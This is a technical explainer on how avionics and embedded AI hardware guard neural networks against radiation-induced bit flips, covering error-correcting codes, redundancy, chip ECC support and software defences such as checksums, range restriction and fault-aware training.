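Much larger systems may follow soon. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a 72-GPU computer it designed with SpaceX for launch in 2027. Nvidia says the system tolerates radiation and can recover from single-event upsets, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs*. It also cautions that some of the products it described are still in development, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026). If its GPUs were as sensitive as Google's TPU, each system would have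 an uncorrectable memory error about every day and a half and a silent one every three or four days. Nvidia expects such systems to take on some of the inference work now done on Earth. Faults matter less in inference than in training because a brief fault normally spoils only one answer.

Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with the satellite company Planet in early 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s Project Suncatcher*. The satellites will expose Google's hardware to heavy ions, which the proton beam lacked.

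## Which protections do avionics computers already use, and what do they leave exposed?

Avionics designers protect computers in several layers because each method misses some faults. In *Single Event Effects Mitigation Techniques Report*, a study for the FAA, Mutuel (2016) found that every protection reduces speed, takes up chip area or uses more power, and that none covers the full range of single-event effects. The usual methods protect stored data very well but are weaker at protecting calculations in progress. This weakness matters for neural networks because they do an enormous amount of arithmetic.

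### Choosing and hardening the chips

A designer can start by choosing chips that have fewer upsets, but this is hard because, as Mutuel found, manufacturers publish very few error rates. Taber and Normand considered shielding against high-energy neutrons impractical, and gave an example of a shield that would weigh more than 800 pounds.

Chip makers can also harden the circuits. One hardened memory cell, called DICE, holds each bit on duplicate internal nodes, so the undisturbed nodes restore the others after a strike. It takes up more space than an ordinary cell, and it can still store a wrong value that arrives as a voltage pulse from the surrounding logic. Preventing latch-up requires other measures, such as guard rings around the transistors, which also take up space.

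Airliners generally don't use radiation-hardened chips, which Daniels describes as bigger, heavier and slower than ordinary ones, and as using more power. According to Mutuel, aviation is also too small a market to make special manufacturing processes affordable. Designers therefore accept that commercial chips will have upsets and focus on correcting or outvoting the resulting errors.

### Parity

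Parity detects a flipped bit with the least extra hardware, adding one bit to each word of memory. The computer sets this bit so that, for example, the total number of 1s in the word is odd. A single flip makes the number even, which reveals the error but not its position. Two flips in the same word leave the number odd, so they go unnoticed.

Parity cannot repair damaged data, so the computer needs a good copy from elsewhere. This works well for a cache, a small, fast memory that mostly holds copies of data from main memory. If the damaged word was the only up-to-date copy, the computer may have to restart and lose the data.

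Mutuel cites evaluations of the C-17, a military transport aircraft, in which error-correcting code protected the main memory well, but upsets in parity-protected cache could require a reconfiguration every two or three hours. Upsets in unprotected parts, such as FPGAs and microprocessors, could require a reboot every 200 to 300 hours.

### How an error-correcting code finds the flipped bit

A Hamming code uses several overlapping parity checks, so the pattern of failed checks gives the position of the error. The smallest useful version stores four data bits with three check bits. The check bits are in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data bits are in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7.

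Checks 1, 2 and 4 each cover the positions whose numbers include the check's own number when written as a sum of 1, 2 and 4. For example, 6 is 4 + 2, so checks 2 and 4 cover position 6. The computer sets each check bit so that the positions it covers contain an even number of 1s. It therefore stores the data bits 1011 as 0110011.

Suppose a particle flips position 6, so that the word becomes 0110001. When the computer reads it, two of the three checks fail:

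| Check | Positions covered | Number of 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2 | Pass |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 3 | Fail |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | Fail |

Adding the numbers of the failed checks, 2 + 4, gives 6, the position of the flipped bit. The computer flips it back.

This small code cannot handle two flips. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only check 1 fails, so the computer flips position 1, which was right, and the word now has three errors. Memory designers prevent this with one more parity bit that covers the whole word. The total number of 1s is odd after one flip and even after two, but after two flips at least one of the other checks still fails, so the computer detects an error it cannot correct. Three flips can still look like one and lead to a wrong correction with no warning.

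Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. A 32-bit word needs seven check bits, which add 22% to the memory, and a 64-bit word needs eight, which add 12.5%. Checking also takes time. Mutuel explains that a processor may start work on uncorrected data and have to go back if the check fails, so designers have traditionally used error-correcting code in main memory and slower caches rather than in the fastest memories.

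Error correction still has a very large benefit over parity alone. Taber and Normand calculated this for a 16-megabyte memory on six-hour flights, assuming a higher upset rate than they had measured at normal voltage. With parity alone, an uncorrectable error would occur every 1.7 hours on average. With a code that corrects one error per word, it would take 352 years for two separate upsets to occur in the same word.

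Manufacturing defects can leave parts of a memory chip unprotected even if it has built-in error correction. In an example from Taber and Normand, such a chip has 1,000 defective cells, each in a different 137-bit word. The code can correct for the defects but not for a further upset in any of those words, which leaves 137,000 bits exposed. They recommend screening out chips with such defects if the built-in code is the only protection.

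### Scrubbing, interleaving and the 25-megabyte network

A single error can remain in a word that the computer seldom reads until a second upset makes the word uncorrectable. Scrubbing prevents this by reading the whole memory at regular intervals and writing back corrected values. It adds some memory traffic and uses some power. The Space Shuttle's computers scrubbed their memory every 1.678 seconds. Taber and Normand report that these computers had between 31 and 161 upsets per mission and corrected all of them.

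In the earlier example, a 25-megabyte network in SRAM had 0.06 upsets per hour at cruising altitude. Stored as 64-bit words with eight check bits each, the network takes up 3.125 million words of 72 bits. The check bits can flip too, so the memory has about 0.068 upsets per hour, or 2.16 × 10⁻⁸ per word. If the computer scrubs once an hour, the expected number of words that two separate particles hit in that hour is:

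3.125 × 10⁶ × (2.16 × 10⁻⁸)² ÷ 2 ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is one such event in about 1.4 billion flight hours, so separate hits are not a serious problem.

A single particle that flips neighbouring cells is a much bigger problem than two separate hits in one word. Taber and Normand estimated that up to 2% of upsets in flight affected more than one bit. At 2%, the network's memory would have about 1.4 × 10⁻³ multiple-cell upsets per hour, or one every 740 hours. If the neighbouring cells belong to the same word, the code cannot correct them, and such upsets would be almost two million times as frequent as two separate hits. Scrubbing every second instead of every hour would not reduce them, because the bits flip at the same moment.

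Interleaving solves most of this problem by placing the bits of each word far apart on the chip, with bits of other words between them. A particle that flips three neighbouring cells then causes one error in each of three words, and the code corrects all three. The IEC calls any upset of several bits in a chip a multiple-cell upset, and uses the term multiple-bit upset only when the bits belong to the same word.

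Interleaving, which spaces out the bits of each word, adds wiring and delay, so it does not suit the fastest memories. A cluster of flips can also be wider than the spacing. According to tests that Taber and Normand cite, some memory chips separate the bits of a word by eight or more cells, while in others neighbouring cells in a row always belong to the same word. A designer needs to know which kind a chip is. Designers can also build each word from several chips, with one bit from each.

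The 2% figure may be too low for some memories. Taber and Normand describe three one-megabit SRAM chips in which about 2%, 10% and 20% of heavy-ion events flipped more than one bit. At 20%, the network's memory would have a multiple-cell upset every 74 hours. Most of these would probably involve two bits, so the code would at least detect them, and the computer could reload the affected weights from permanent storage. Larger clusters are more dangerous because the code may miscorrect them.

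Faster scrubbing becomes more useful in a solar storm, because the number of times two separate upsets hit the same word rises with the square of the upset rate. In the worst hour of the February 1956 storm, the unprotected network would have had 63 upsets. With error correction, the chance of two separate hits in one word during that hour would be about 8 × 10⁻⁴ with hourly scrubbing and about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ with scrubbing every minute. But the memory would also have about 1.4 multiple-cell upsets in that hour, so interleaving would still matter more than faster scrubbing.

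### Lockstep and triple modular redundancy

Error-correcting code protects stored data, but a processor can calculate a wrong value and store it with valid check bits. Lockstep catches many such errors. Two processors run the same instructions on the same inputs, and a comparator raises an alarm if their outputs differ. Designers often run one processor a few clock cycles behind the other, so that one electrical disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both.

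Lockstep needs twice the circuitry, and when the two processors disagree, it cannot identify which one is right. The system has to repeat the work, restart the pair or hand over to another computer. Lockstep also misses errors in data that both processors read from the same place. If a bit has flipped in a neural network's stored weight, both processors will calculate the same wrong answer, and the comparison will find no difference.

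Triple modular redundancy adds a third copy and a majority vote, so the system can continue with the right answer while it repairs the copy that failed. Daniels calls redundancy the main protection against upsets in avionics. Designers use it at every scale, from three flip-flops on a chip to three separate computers. If each copy has a probability R of working throughout a flight, and the voter never fails, the probability that at least two work is:

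3R² − 2R³

In an example from Taber and Normand, a single memory with parity has an 87% chance of getting through an hour without an error, and three with a majority voter have a 95% chance. The benefit disappears on long flights if nothing repairs the failed copies. Once each copy's chance of remaining error-free falls below one half, at least two of the three are more likely to have errors than a single copy would be, so three copies are worse than one. For soft errors, a system can avoid this by regularly copying the majority value back to all three.

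Triplication adds about 200% to the circuit area. The voter can fail too, so some designs triplicate it as well. In an FPGA, a flipped configuration bit can change the logic, so the FPGA needs triplicated logic as well as triplicated storage, and scrubbing to repair the bit.

Mutuel also warns that chip design software may undo the protection, because it tries to remove redundant circuits, and that an ordinary simulation does not reveal a defect in one copy, because the other two outvote it. Engineers have to inspect the finished circuit description or inject faults to make sure all three copies work.

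Voting protects against a fault in one copy, but not against a software bug or wrong input that all three share. The voting rules also have to be right. On Qantas Flight 72, two of the three air data units were working normally, but the flight control computers still used wrong values from the third.

### Watchdogs and resets

A watchdog is a timer that restarts a computer unless the software regularly signals that it is still running. It is the usual remedy for a functional interrupt, in which a chip stops operating properly. Mutuel gives the example of a processor that executes a halt instruction by mistake, perhaps because an upset sent it to the wrong part of memory.

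A watchdog costs little, but the computer is unavailable while it restarts, so another computer may have to take over. A watchdog also detects only a failure to respond. A flipped weight normally doesn't change how long a neural network takes to run, so the watchdog would not detect a resulting wrong answer.

### Three copies of critical data

Software can add protection without changing the hardware. Daniels describes an example from the early 2000s, the system that extends and retracts the Airbus A380's landing gear. The system already had redundant hardware, but EASA also required the software to protect against upsets. The developers identified the values that could cause a hazard if wrong and kept three copies of each.

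One of the three copies was inverted, so the value 1011 was stored as 1011, 1011 and 0100. The inverted copy was probably meant to expose faults that force every bit to the same value, since three ordinary copies that all read 0000 would appear to agree. When one copy disagreed with the other two, the software restored it and recorded the event in permanent memory. Daniels suspects that this happens quite often at cruising altitude but gives no counts.

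Triple storage uses three times the memory for the protected data, and the software needs time to compare the copies. It protects only the data on the developers' list, so a mistake in the hazard analysis can leave important data unprotected. It also can't correct a value that the processor calculated wrongly, because all three copies will be wrong. Daniels suspects that a lack of triple storage contributed to the pitch-down on JetBlue Flight 1230.

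The aviation industry has a longer list of software measures in DO-248C, a document that supports the software standard DO-178C. Daniels, who helped to write the standard, summarises the list. Some of the measures suit neural networks much better than others:

| Measure in DO-248C | Use for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Regular checksums on critical memory | Good for weights, which should never change in flight |
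| Constants in read-only memory | Protects the original weights, but not the working copies in faster memory |
| Regular flushing of the cache | Limits how long a flipped weight can stay in the cache |
| Repeated calculations | Catches a brief fault in the arithmetic, but not a flipped weight |
| Triple storage of critical values | Possible, but would expand a 25-megabyte network to 75 megabytes |
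| Few variables whose corruption has serious effects | Hard to achieve with 25 million weights |

Other items on the list apply to the ordinary program around the network. One is to avoid tests for exact equality. If a loop stops only when its counter equals 100 and a flip changes the counter from 99 to 115, the loop will run past its end, whereas a test for "100 or more" would stop it. Another item is to check that a memory address is within the expected range before using it.

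A checksum and a clean copy in permanent storage can protect a neural network's weights with less memory than storing three copies. The computer regularly recalculates the checksum and reloads the weights if the result has changed. But the network may give wrong answers between an error and the next check, so the interval between checks has to be short enough for the aircraft to tolerate those answers.

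### Why GPUs and neural accelerators are harder to protect

An accelerator passes values through thousands of arithmetic circuits, and a value may spend only one clock cycle in a pipeline register between steps. That leaves little time to calculate and check an error-correcting code. Ordinary memory codes also can't protect data through a multiplication, because the check bits of a product can't be calculated simply from the check bits of the two numbers multiplied. Designers could triplicate the registers, but an accelerator has so many that this would add a lot of circuitry.

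Schedulers and other control circuits are also exposed, and one upset there can corrupt 32 results at once, as happened in the beam tests on GPUs. Error-correcting code cannot repair these results, because they are already wrong when the GPU calculates their check bits.

Two accelerators in lockstep would catch many of these faults, but the second large chip would need its own power and cooling. A comparator can check for exact agreement only if two healthy chips always produce identical results, and GPUs often don't. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the format has too few digits to record the added 1, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. A GPU may add numbers in whatever order its threads finish, so correct runs can differ slightly.

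Designers have several ways around this, each with a drawback. They can force the GPU to use a fixed order, which may slow it down. They can allow small differences, but then they have to choose a limit, and errors below it go undetected. Checksums on matrix products add much less overhead than a second GPU but have the same problem with rounding. Designers can also compare only the final answers, such as the top class in an image classifier. This ignores harmless differences but detects a fault only once it changes an answer.

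Integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the number format. This makes integer-only networks much better suited to exact comparison, which is a good reason to prefer them in aircraft even if they are no more tolerant of faults.

### What makers of embedded chips document

Embedded accelerators are small enough for a vehicle, robot or aircraft, and many have optional error correction (ECC) for their main memory. Nvidia's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)* describes two versions for the IGX Thor. Inline ECC stores the check bits in ordinary memory and takes up a sixteenth of it. Alt-Link ECC stores them in a separate area inside certain Micron memory chips, so software can use the full capacity. The system can also scrub the memory continuously in the background.

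After a double-bit error, the IGX Thor resets and stops using the affected page of memory. Retiring the page makes sense if a cell is defective, but it is unnecessary (though harmless) after an upset. In flight, the reset is a bigger concern than the lost page because the accelerator stops working until it restarts.

Closely related products can differ in their ECC support. Nvidia (2026), the February data sheet for the Jetson Thor modules, lists Alt-Link ECC for the T5000 but no ECC for the T4000. In *ECC on Jetson Orin Nano*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a reply states that only the AGX Orin Industrial supports ECC in the previous generation. A user in another thread, *How do I check or test Memory ECC feature on AGX*, found that ECC left 56 gigabytes of memory available, seven-eighths of the total. Forum posts are weaker evidence than a manual, so a designer should confirm both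 points with Nvidia.

A chip that supports error correction may not be using it. Nvidia's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code* says that on an Nvidia platform for self-driving cars, error correction is on by default in production safety software but off in non-safety software. On Texas Instruments' TDA4VE processor, it covers only the regions of memory that the developer selects. In *Deploying DDR Inline ECC on TDA4VE*, Meng, Bai and Song recommend covering all of the memory in safety-critical systems. They list neural-network parameters among the data to protect if the developer covers only part of it. The processor must first write known data to all the protected memory, which took about 147 milliseconds for four gigabytes.

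Texas Instruments' *Enabling TI's inline ECC for DDR* advises developers to protect code and data but not large image buffers. This compromise is reasonable for a network that processes video, because a flipped bit in an image does less lasting harm than one in a weight.

Developers also need to test that the protection works. According to NXP's *i.MX 8M Plus Inline ECC function*, the memory settings supplied with that chip's evaluation board appear to enable error correction, but the correction does not work properly until the developer generates new settings. Meng's *DDR Inline ECC Error Injection and Validation Guide* recommends injecting errors to check that the system detects, reports and handles them.

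Chipmakers document redundancy mainly for the processors that supervise the chip. The IGX Thor has a "safety island", a redundant set of processors with its own memory, power supply and clocks. In a product brief, Nvidia rates the island's protection against random hardware faults at SIL 3 on a four-level industrial scale, and the whole chip's at SIL 2. The island monitors the rest of the chip and can respond when another part reports a fault. But it does not duplicate the GPU, so a wrong GPU result that triggers no fault report could go undetected unless the developer adds a separate check. Texas Instruments (2024) similarly describes error correction and parity on the memories of the AM67A's R5F control processors, which are separate from the chip's neural accelerator.

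Error correction in main memory also does not cover the SRAM buffers inside an accelerator, which need their own protection. By the earlier estimates, the 25-megabyte network would have about 140 times as many upsets if stored in SRAM as in DRAM. An unprotected SRAM buffer of about 175 kilobytes would therefore have as many upsets as the entire network in unprotected DRAM.

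## Which software and training methods make a network tolerate bit flips?

Triple modular redundancy can protect a network's arithmetic, but it needs about three times the circuitry. Researchers have proposed lower-overhead methods that exploit the structure of neural networks. Some check or limit the values inside a network, some protect only its most vulnerable parts, and others train it to tolerate errors. Which method helps depends largely on whether the fault is in a stored weight or in the arithmetic.

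### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks a product by comparing its column sums with the expected sums, which a computer can work out from the input matrices without calculating the product itself.

Suppose the first matrix has the rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, and the second has the rows 5, 6 and 7, 8. Their product has the rows 19, 22 and 43, 50. The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these totals by the second matrix gives the expected column sums of the product:

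4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

The actual column sums match, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. The same method works for rows. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of the product should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

Now suppose a flipped bit turns 43 into 107:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual row sum | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
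| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 107 | 50 | 157 | 93 |
| Actual column sum | 126 | 72 | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The first column is off by 64, which reveals the error but not its position. The second row is also off by 64, so the wrong entry is in row 2, column 1, and subtracting 64 restores it to 43.

The column check adds a smaller share of computation as the matrices grow. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, and the check adds a million, or 0.1%. The real overhead is higher because the chip also has to add up the columns and compare the totals.

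Row and column checks can also correct several errors in a single row. When a fault corrupts a rectangular block, different combinations of errors can produce the same totals, so the computer has to repeat the multiplication. Two errors in one column can cancel out, but this is very unlikely when a fault produces random values.

As with language models, these checksums normally miss a weight that was already wrong when they were calculated. A designer can avoid this by calculating the weights' column sums before the flight and storing them with error correction. If the 3 in the first matrix later became 7, the product's columns would add up to 82 and 96, but the stored sums would still give 62 and 72. The computer could detect the mismatch and reload the weights.

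Some steps in a network are not matrix multiplications, so these checksums do not cover them. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, found that vision transformers tolerate faults in matrix multiplication better than convolutional networks generally do, but contain more of the fragile non-linear steps, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

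### Rounding errors and the statistical version

With integers, the two totals agree exactly unless an error has occurred. But rounding can make floating-point totals differ slightly even without an error, so the check must ignore differences below a threshold.

Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart. Rounding can therefore put one addition off by up to about 0.00003, and a thousand additions off by up to about 0.03. A threshold of 0.03 would prevent false alarms from these additions. The check would miss smaller errors, but this is usually acceptable because they rarely change a network's answer. In 16-bit floating point, the spacing near 1,000 is 0.5, so a check that computed its totals in that format would need a much higher threshold.

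Invalid values need a separate test because any comparison of "not a number" with a threshold is false. A program that raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds the threshold will therefore let an invalid result through.

A threshold can also allow for errors that are real but harmless. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, designed an accelerator that recalculates a result only when the errors are likely to affect a language model's output. Their circuit works in four steps:

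1. It compares the expected and actual sum of each column.
2. It adds up the differences to get the total deviation.
3. It sets a size limit for individual errors, which falls as the total deviation rises, and counts the columns whose error exceeds the limit.
4. It repeats the multiplication only if the count is above a second limit.

The researchers chose both limits by injecting faults into the model. They measured the damage mainly with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. With the supply voltage reduced from 0.9 to 0.72 volts, errors in one component of a small model raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with the new circuit. The circuit added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power. Repeating the calculation after every error would also have kept the model accurate, so the benefit of the statistical rule is lower energy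 use, in this case 23% less than earlier methods.

The savings were only 2% to 3% in the attention output and the down-projection, two components that tolerate errors badly. Xie and colleagues point out that both feed into a normalisation step, which rescales a whole list of values using their average size or spread, so one huge error distorts every value. This explains the results better than Huang and colleagues' suggestion that the down-projection is fragile because it compresses its input, since the attention output is also fragile and does not compress anything.

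The statistical rule is much less useful for radiation than for low voltage, where errors are so frequent that repeating every faulty calculation wastes energy. In flight, upsets in the arithmetic are so rare that repeating the calculation after each one would use almost no extra energy. The rule can also leave a single error uncorrected in the less sensitive components, however large the error. An aircraft designer would do better with the ordinary checksum. *ReaLM* also assumes that error-correcting code protects the memory, and leaves out the arithmetic a model uses when it writes text for one user at a time.

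### Range restriction

Range restriction limits the damage from very large errors without detecting them. Ranger, a method by Chen and colleagues, records the smallest and largest values that each layer produces on normal data, then adds limits based on them to the trained network. If a value falls outside its range, the network replaces it with the nearest limit. Some other clipping methods replace it with zero.

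In an earlier example, a flipped exponent bit turned a product of 0.1 into about 6,554. If the layer's normal maximum is 6, range restriction reduces the result to 6, which is still wrong but no longer outweighs all the other inputs to the next layer. If the flip had changed the weight from 0.5 to 0.75, the product would have been 0.15, and range restriction would have left the error unchanged because 0.15 is well within the normal range.

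A designer can also build the limit into the network's activation function. ReLU6 is ReLU with its output capped at 6. *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training* (Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2025) tested both functions by training a 44-layer image classifier with each and injecting faults into its layers. ReLU6 reduced the accuracy lost to faults by 42% on a ten-class task and by 17% on a hundred-class task. ReLU6 needs no extra layers, but it does not remove invalid values, so the team added a separate filter for those.

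*Global Clipper*, or *Global Clipper* (2024) in full citation, applies range restriction to transformer-based object detectors.

Range restriction does little for networks with 8-bit weights, because a bit flip cannot make such a weight very large. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) tested it on six small 8-bit networks that predict a number, such as a house price or the remaining life of a jet engine. Ordinary clipping left 98% of the error that bit flips added, and Ranger left 99%. Predicting a number is a harder test than classification, since any change in the output makes the answer less accurate.

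Setting the limits from normal data carries a further risk. An unusual image can produce a large value without any fault, and clipping that value might make the answer worse.

### Protecting only the vulnerable parts

Some layers tolerate far more errors than others, so designers can save resources by protecting only the fragile ones. They inject faults into one layer at a time and measure the average loss of accuracy. They then duplicate or triplicate the layers with the largest losses and repeat the injections to check the result. Triplicating a layer that does a tenth of the network's arithmetic adds 20% to the total, compared with 200% for triplicating the whole network. Each copy of a layer needs its own stored set of weights, or one flipped weight will make all the copies wrong.

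The most vulnerable layer varies between networks, so a designer has to test each network rather than follow a general rule. Debnath and colleagues corrupted 1% of the values in a layer and found that AlexNet was most vulnerable in its second convolutional layer, where accuracy fell by an average of 58 percentage points. The most vulnerable layer was the first in ResNet18 and the last in VGG16.

Designers can also protect individual bits. In the networks that Ma and Bloom tested, the sign bit caused 56% of the damage from single flips, the next bit 32%, and the other six 13%. Error-correcting code for the sign bit alone took 2% more memory and removed 36% of the additional error at the lower fault rates. Protecting all eight bits took 12.5% more memory and removed 51%. Even these fault rates were far above those in flight, where full error correction would fix nearly every flip. Ma and Bloom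 also cite work in which a less significant bit often did more harm than a more significant one, so a bit's position does not reliably predict the damage.

Another option is to store the check bits inside the weights, in place of bits that hardly affect the answer. Cano-Páez and colleagues cite one such method, Stegano-ECC, which needed no extra memory and prevented any loss of accuracy in ResNet-50 when one bit in a million was wrong. When one bit in 10,000 was wrong, accuracy still fell by 45 percentage points. Cano-Páez and colleagues object that a designer short of memory would already have removed such unimportant bits, which is a fair objection for 8-bit networks but less so for 32-bit ones.

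RAPID-DNN, the method by Debnath and colleagues, uses the ranking of layers to help divide a network between two kinds of accelerator. It searches for a division that balances speed, energy use and accuracy under faults. With 10% of values corrupted, average accuracy across five image classifiers was 57.3%, compared with 47.5% for a method that considers only speed and energy. The new divisions took 2.4% more time and used 3.3% more energy on average. Most of the 9.8-point improvement came from including faults in the search at all, and measuring each layer's vulnerability added only 2.3 points.

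The benefit nearly disappears at lower fault rates. With 1% of values corrupted, RAPID-DNN improved accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Even that rate means more than 100,000 wrong weights in ResNet18, whereas at cruising altitude about one bit in its memory would flip every 18 hours. It is also unclear why moving a layer from one accelerator to the other should make it more tolerant, because the study uses the same number format and fault model for both. The results come from simulation, so a test on real chips would still have to show that one accelerator protects a layer better than the other.

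### Training a network with faults

Fault-aware training corrupts some of the network's values while the network learns, so it favours weights that give the right answer despite the errors. The finished network needs no extra calculation, but its designers have to train and validate it again.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues developed DieHardNet, which combines this training with ReLU6 and two other changes. In each training step, the program corrupted the output of one convolutional layer for 75% of the images. The injected errors grew larger as training went on. Corrupting every image stopped the network from learning. Training took up to 30% longer than normal.

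Training with single wrong values did not make the network more reliable, but training with blocks of wrong values, like those seen in beam tests, worked as well as training with all the error patterns together.

The order of the layers also mattered. Networks usually apply batch normalisation before the activation function, which lets very large errors distort the averages that batch normalisation learns during fault-aware training. The team therefore put ReLU6 first to clip the errors before normalisation. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version lost when the team injected faults.

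| Version of the network | Loss with ten classes | Loss with a hundred classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| ReLU6 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| ReLU6 and fault-aware training | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ReLU6 and new layer order | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 5.9 | 7.5 |

On the ten-class task, ReLU6 alone accounted for more than half of the improvement, and adding fault-aware training to the other two changes improved the result by a further 1.8 percentage points. DieHardNet was slightly less accurate without faults, at 91.3% compared with 92.2%.

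The team next injected faults into individual GPU instructions, including faults that corrupted all 32 threads of a warp. The share of faults that changed the classification fell from 10.65% to 0.10% on the ten-class task, the basis for the paper's claim of up to a 100-fold improvement. With 2,000 injections, 0.10% is only two errors, so the true factor could be as low as 30. On the hundred-class task, the share fell from 10.53% to 1.80%, a factor of six.

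The result was more modest in the neutron beam tests. The researchers tested the standard network and the full DieHardNet on two Nvidia GPUs, with a total exposure equal to about 570,000 years at sea level.

| GPU | Reduction in misclassifications |
|---|---|
| Quadro P2000 (2016 architecture) | 3.5 times |
| RTX A2000 (2020 architecture), error correction off | 1.2 times |
| RTX A2000, error correction on | 2.7 times |

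The middle figure could easily be due to chance, since establishing a difference that small would take roughly 250 misclassifications from each network. On the RTX A2000 without error correction, DieHardNet also had 35% more silent errors that left the classification unchanged. The researchers attribute this to the filter for invalid values, which uses additional unprotected registers.

A roughly threefold reduction with no loss of speed is still worthwhile. But the beam test covered only the complete package, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the training. DieHardNet did not prevent crashes either. Turning on error correction made crashes about twice as frequent for DieHardNet and three times as frequent for the standard network, mostly because the GPU stops a program when it detects a double-bit error.

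*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) trains networks to tolerate several bit flips at once, without changing the hardware. This approach suits small networks best, because retraining a large language model with faults would take an enormous amount of computing. It also cannot repair a flipped configuration bit that has changed an FPGA's circuit, as *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) points out.

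### A second network that looks for errors

A faulty network's scores can look wrong for the class it chooses, as in the example of a 5 misread as a 7. ESupNNet, by Cano-Páez and colleagues, trains a small second network to detect, from the scores for all the classes, when a fault has made the answer wrong. The main network needs no changes, and the second one adds only 0.3% to 1.1% more parameters.

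The researchers trained it on scores from five image classifiers, with and without a flipped bit in a parameter. It caught 91% to 95% of the wrong answers and falsely flagged 2.6% to 12% of the right ones. They suggest reloading the parameters and running the image again when it flags an answer.

The false alarms are a serious problem when faults are rare. At 30 camera frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% means about 2,800 false alarms an hour. By the earlier estimate, a badly damaging flip would occur about once every 1,300 flight hours in a 25-megabyte network with 32-bit weights, so practically every alarm would be false. The false-alarm rate might be lower on a healthy network, because half of the right answers in the test came from networks with a flipped bit. The system could respond only after many alarms in a short time, since a flipped weight affects frame after frame.

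A checksum on the stored weights is a better choice than ESupNNet wherever the designer can add one. It catches any single bit flip, avoids ESupNNet's false alarms, and can detect a damaged weight before the network gives a wrong answer. ESupNNet makes more sense when the designer cannot read the network's weights. It performed poorly on one of the five classifiers tested, EfficientNetV2, when many bits were wrong. The tests excluded invalid and infinite results because a simple filter can catch them.

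### A network that repairs its own weights

Ma and Bloom propose a network that can estimate what a damaged weight used to be. Their method, Projection Healing, trains the network so that each row of weights mostly follows a combination of up to 32 cosine waves. A badly corrupted weight then stands out from the pattern. To repair a row, the computer:

1. fits the waves to the row and measures how far each weight is from the fit
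2. flags the row if the largest mismatch is high and stands out from the rest
3. fits the waves again, mostly ignoring the suspicious weights
4. replaces those weights with values from the second fit.

The second fit is necessary because the damaged weight distorts the first. The network repairs its activations the same way, which can reduce the effect of wrong weights that the first check missed.

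The researchers simulated strikes that each flipped between 1 and 256 neighbouring bits, and about a third flipped more than one. They compared how many bits could flip before a network's prediction error rose by a given amount. For a 5% rise, the median across six tasks was 2.0 times the unprotected network's number with their method and 1.6 times with error-correcting code. For a 50% rise, the median was still 2.0 times with their method but fell to 1.1 times with error-correcting code, because too many memory words had several errors.

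The method needs 2.0 to 2.5 times as much arithmetic, even if the computer repairs the stored weights only once every 256 inferences. When there are no faults, it makes predictions worse by a median of 0.3%, but by 11.8% on one task. It cannot simply be added to an existing network, because without the part of the training that shapes the weights, the repairs made the errors worse than having no protection.

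Error-correcting code worked better at the lower fault rates in the study, and the rates on aircraft are far lower than those. Ma and Bloom calculate that 10,000 hours at airliner altitude would flip only 4 bits in 10 million, and call their defence "unmotivated" there. Even their most fragile unprotected network tolerated about 1,600 times as many flips before its error rose by 5%. The SRAM in the earlier 25-megabyte example has a higher upset rate, but the network would still tolerate about 200 times as many flips as that rate would produce. These results are medians, so they might not reflect a rare flip that does much more harm.

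### Did the tests use realistic faults?

The main criticism of this research is that most of the gains were measured in tests with random bit flips, often one at a time. In the earlier GPU tests, more realistic faults caused 8.66 times as many critical errors as single flips. The last column of the table shows which type of fault each test used.

| Method | Measured benefit | Cost | Main blind spot | Faults in the test |
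|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABFT, statistical version | Rise in perplexity cut from 18.54 to 0.29 | 1.4% more chip area, 1.8% more power | Non-linear steps and flipped weights | Random flips in 32-bit totals |
| Range restriction with ReLU6 | 17% to 42% less accuracy lost | Almost none | Errors within the normal range | Single values, lines and blocks |
| Error correction for the sign bit | 36% less additional error | 2% more memory | Other bits and all arithmetic | Simulated bursts in memory |
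| DieHardNet | 1.2 to 3.5 times fewer misclassifications | Up to 30% more training time | Crashes | Neutron beam |
| ESupNNet | Catches 91% to 95% of wrong answers | 0.3% to 1.1% more parameters | False alarms when faults are rare | Flipped bits in parameters |
| Projection Healing | Tolerates about twice as many flips | 2.0 to 2.5 times the arithmetic | Networks not trained for it | Simulated bursts in memory |
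| RAPID-DNN | 9.8 points more accuracy at a 10% fault rate | 2.4% more time, 3.3% more energy | Little benefit at low fault rates | Independent random flips |

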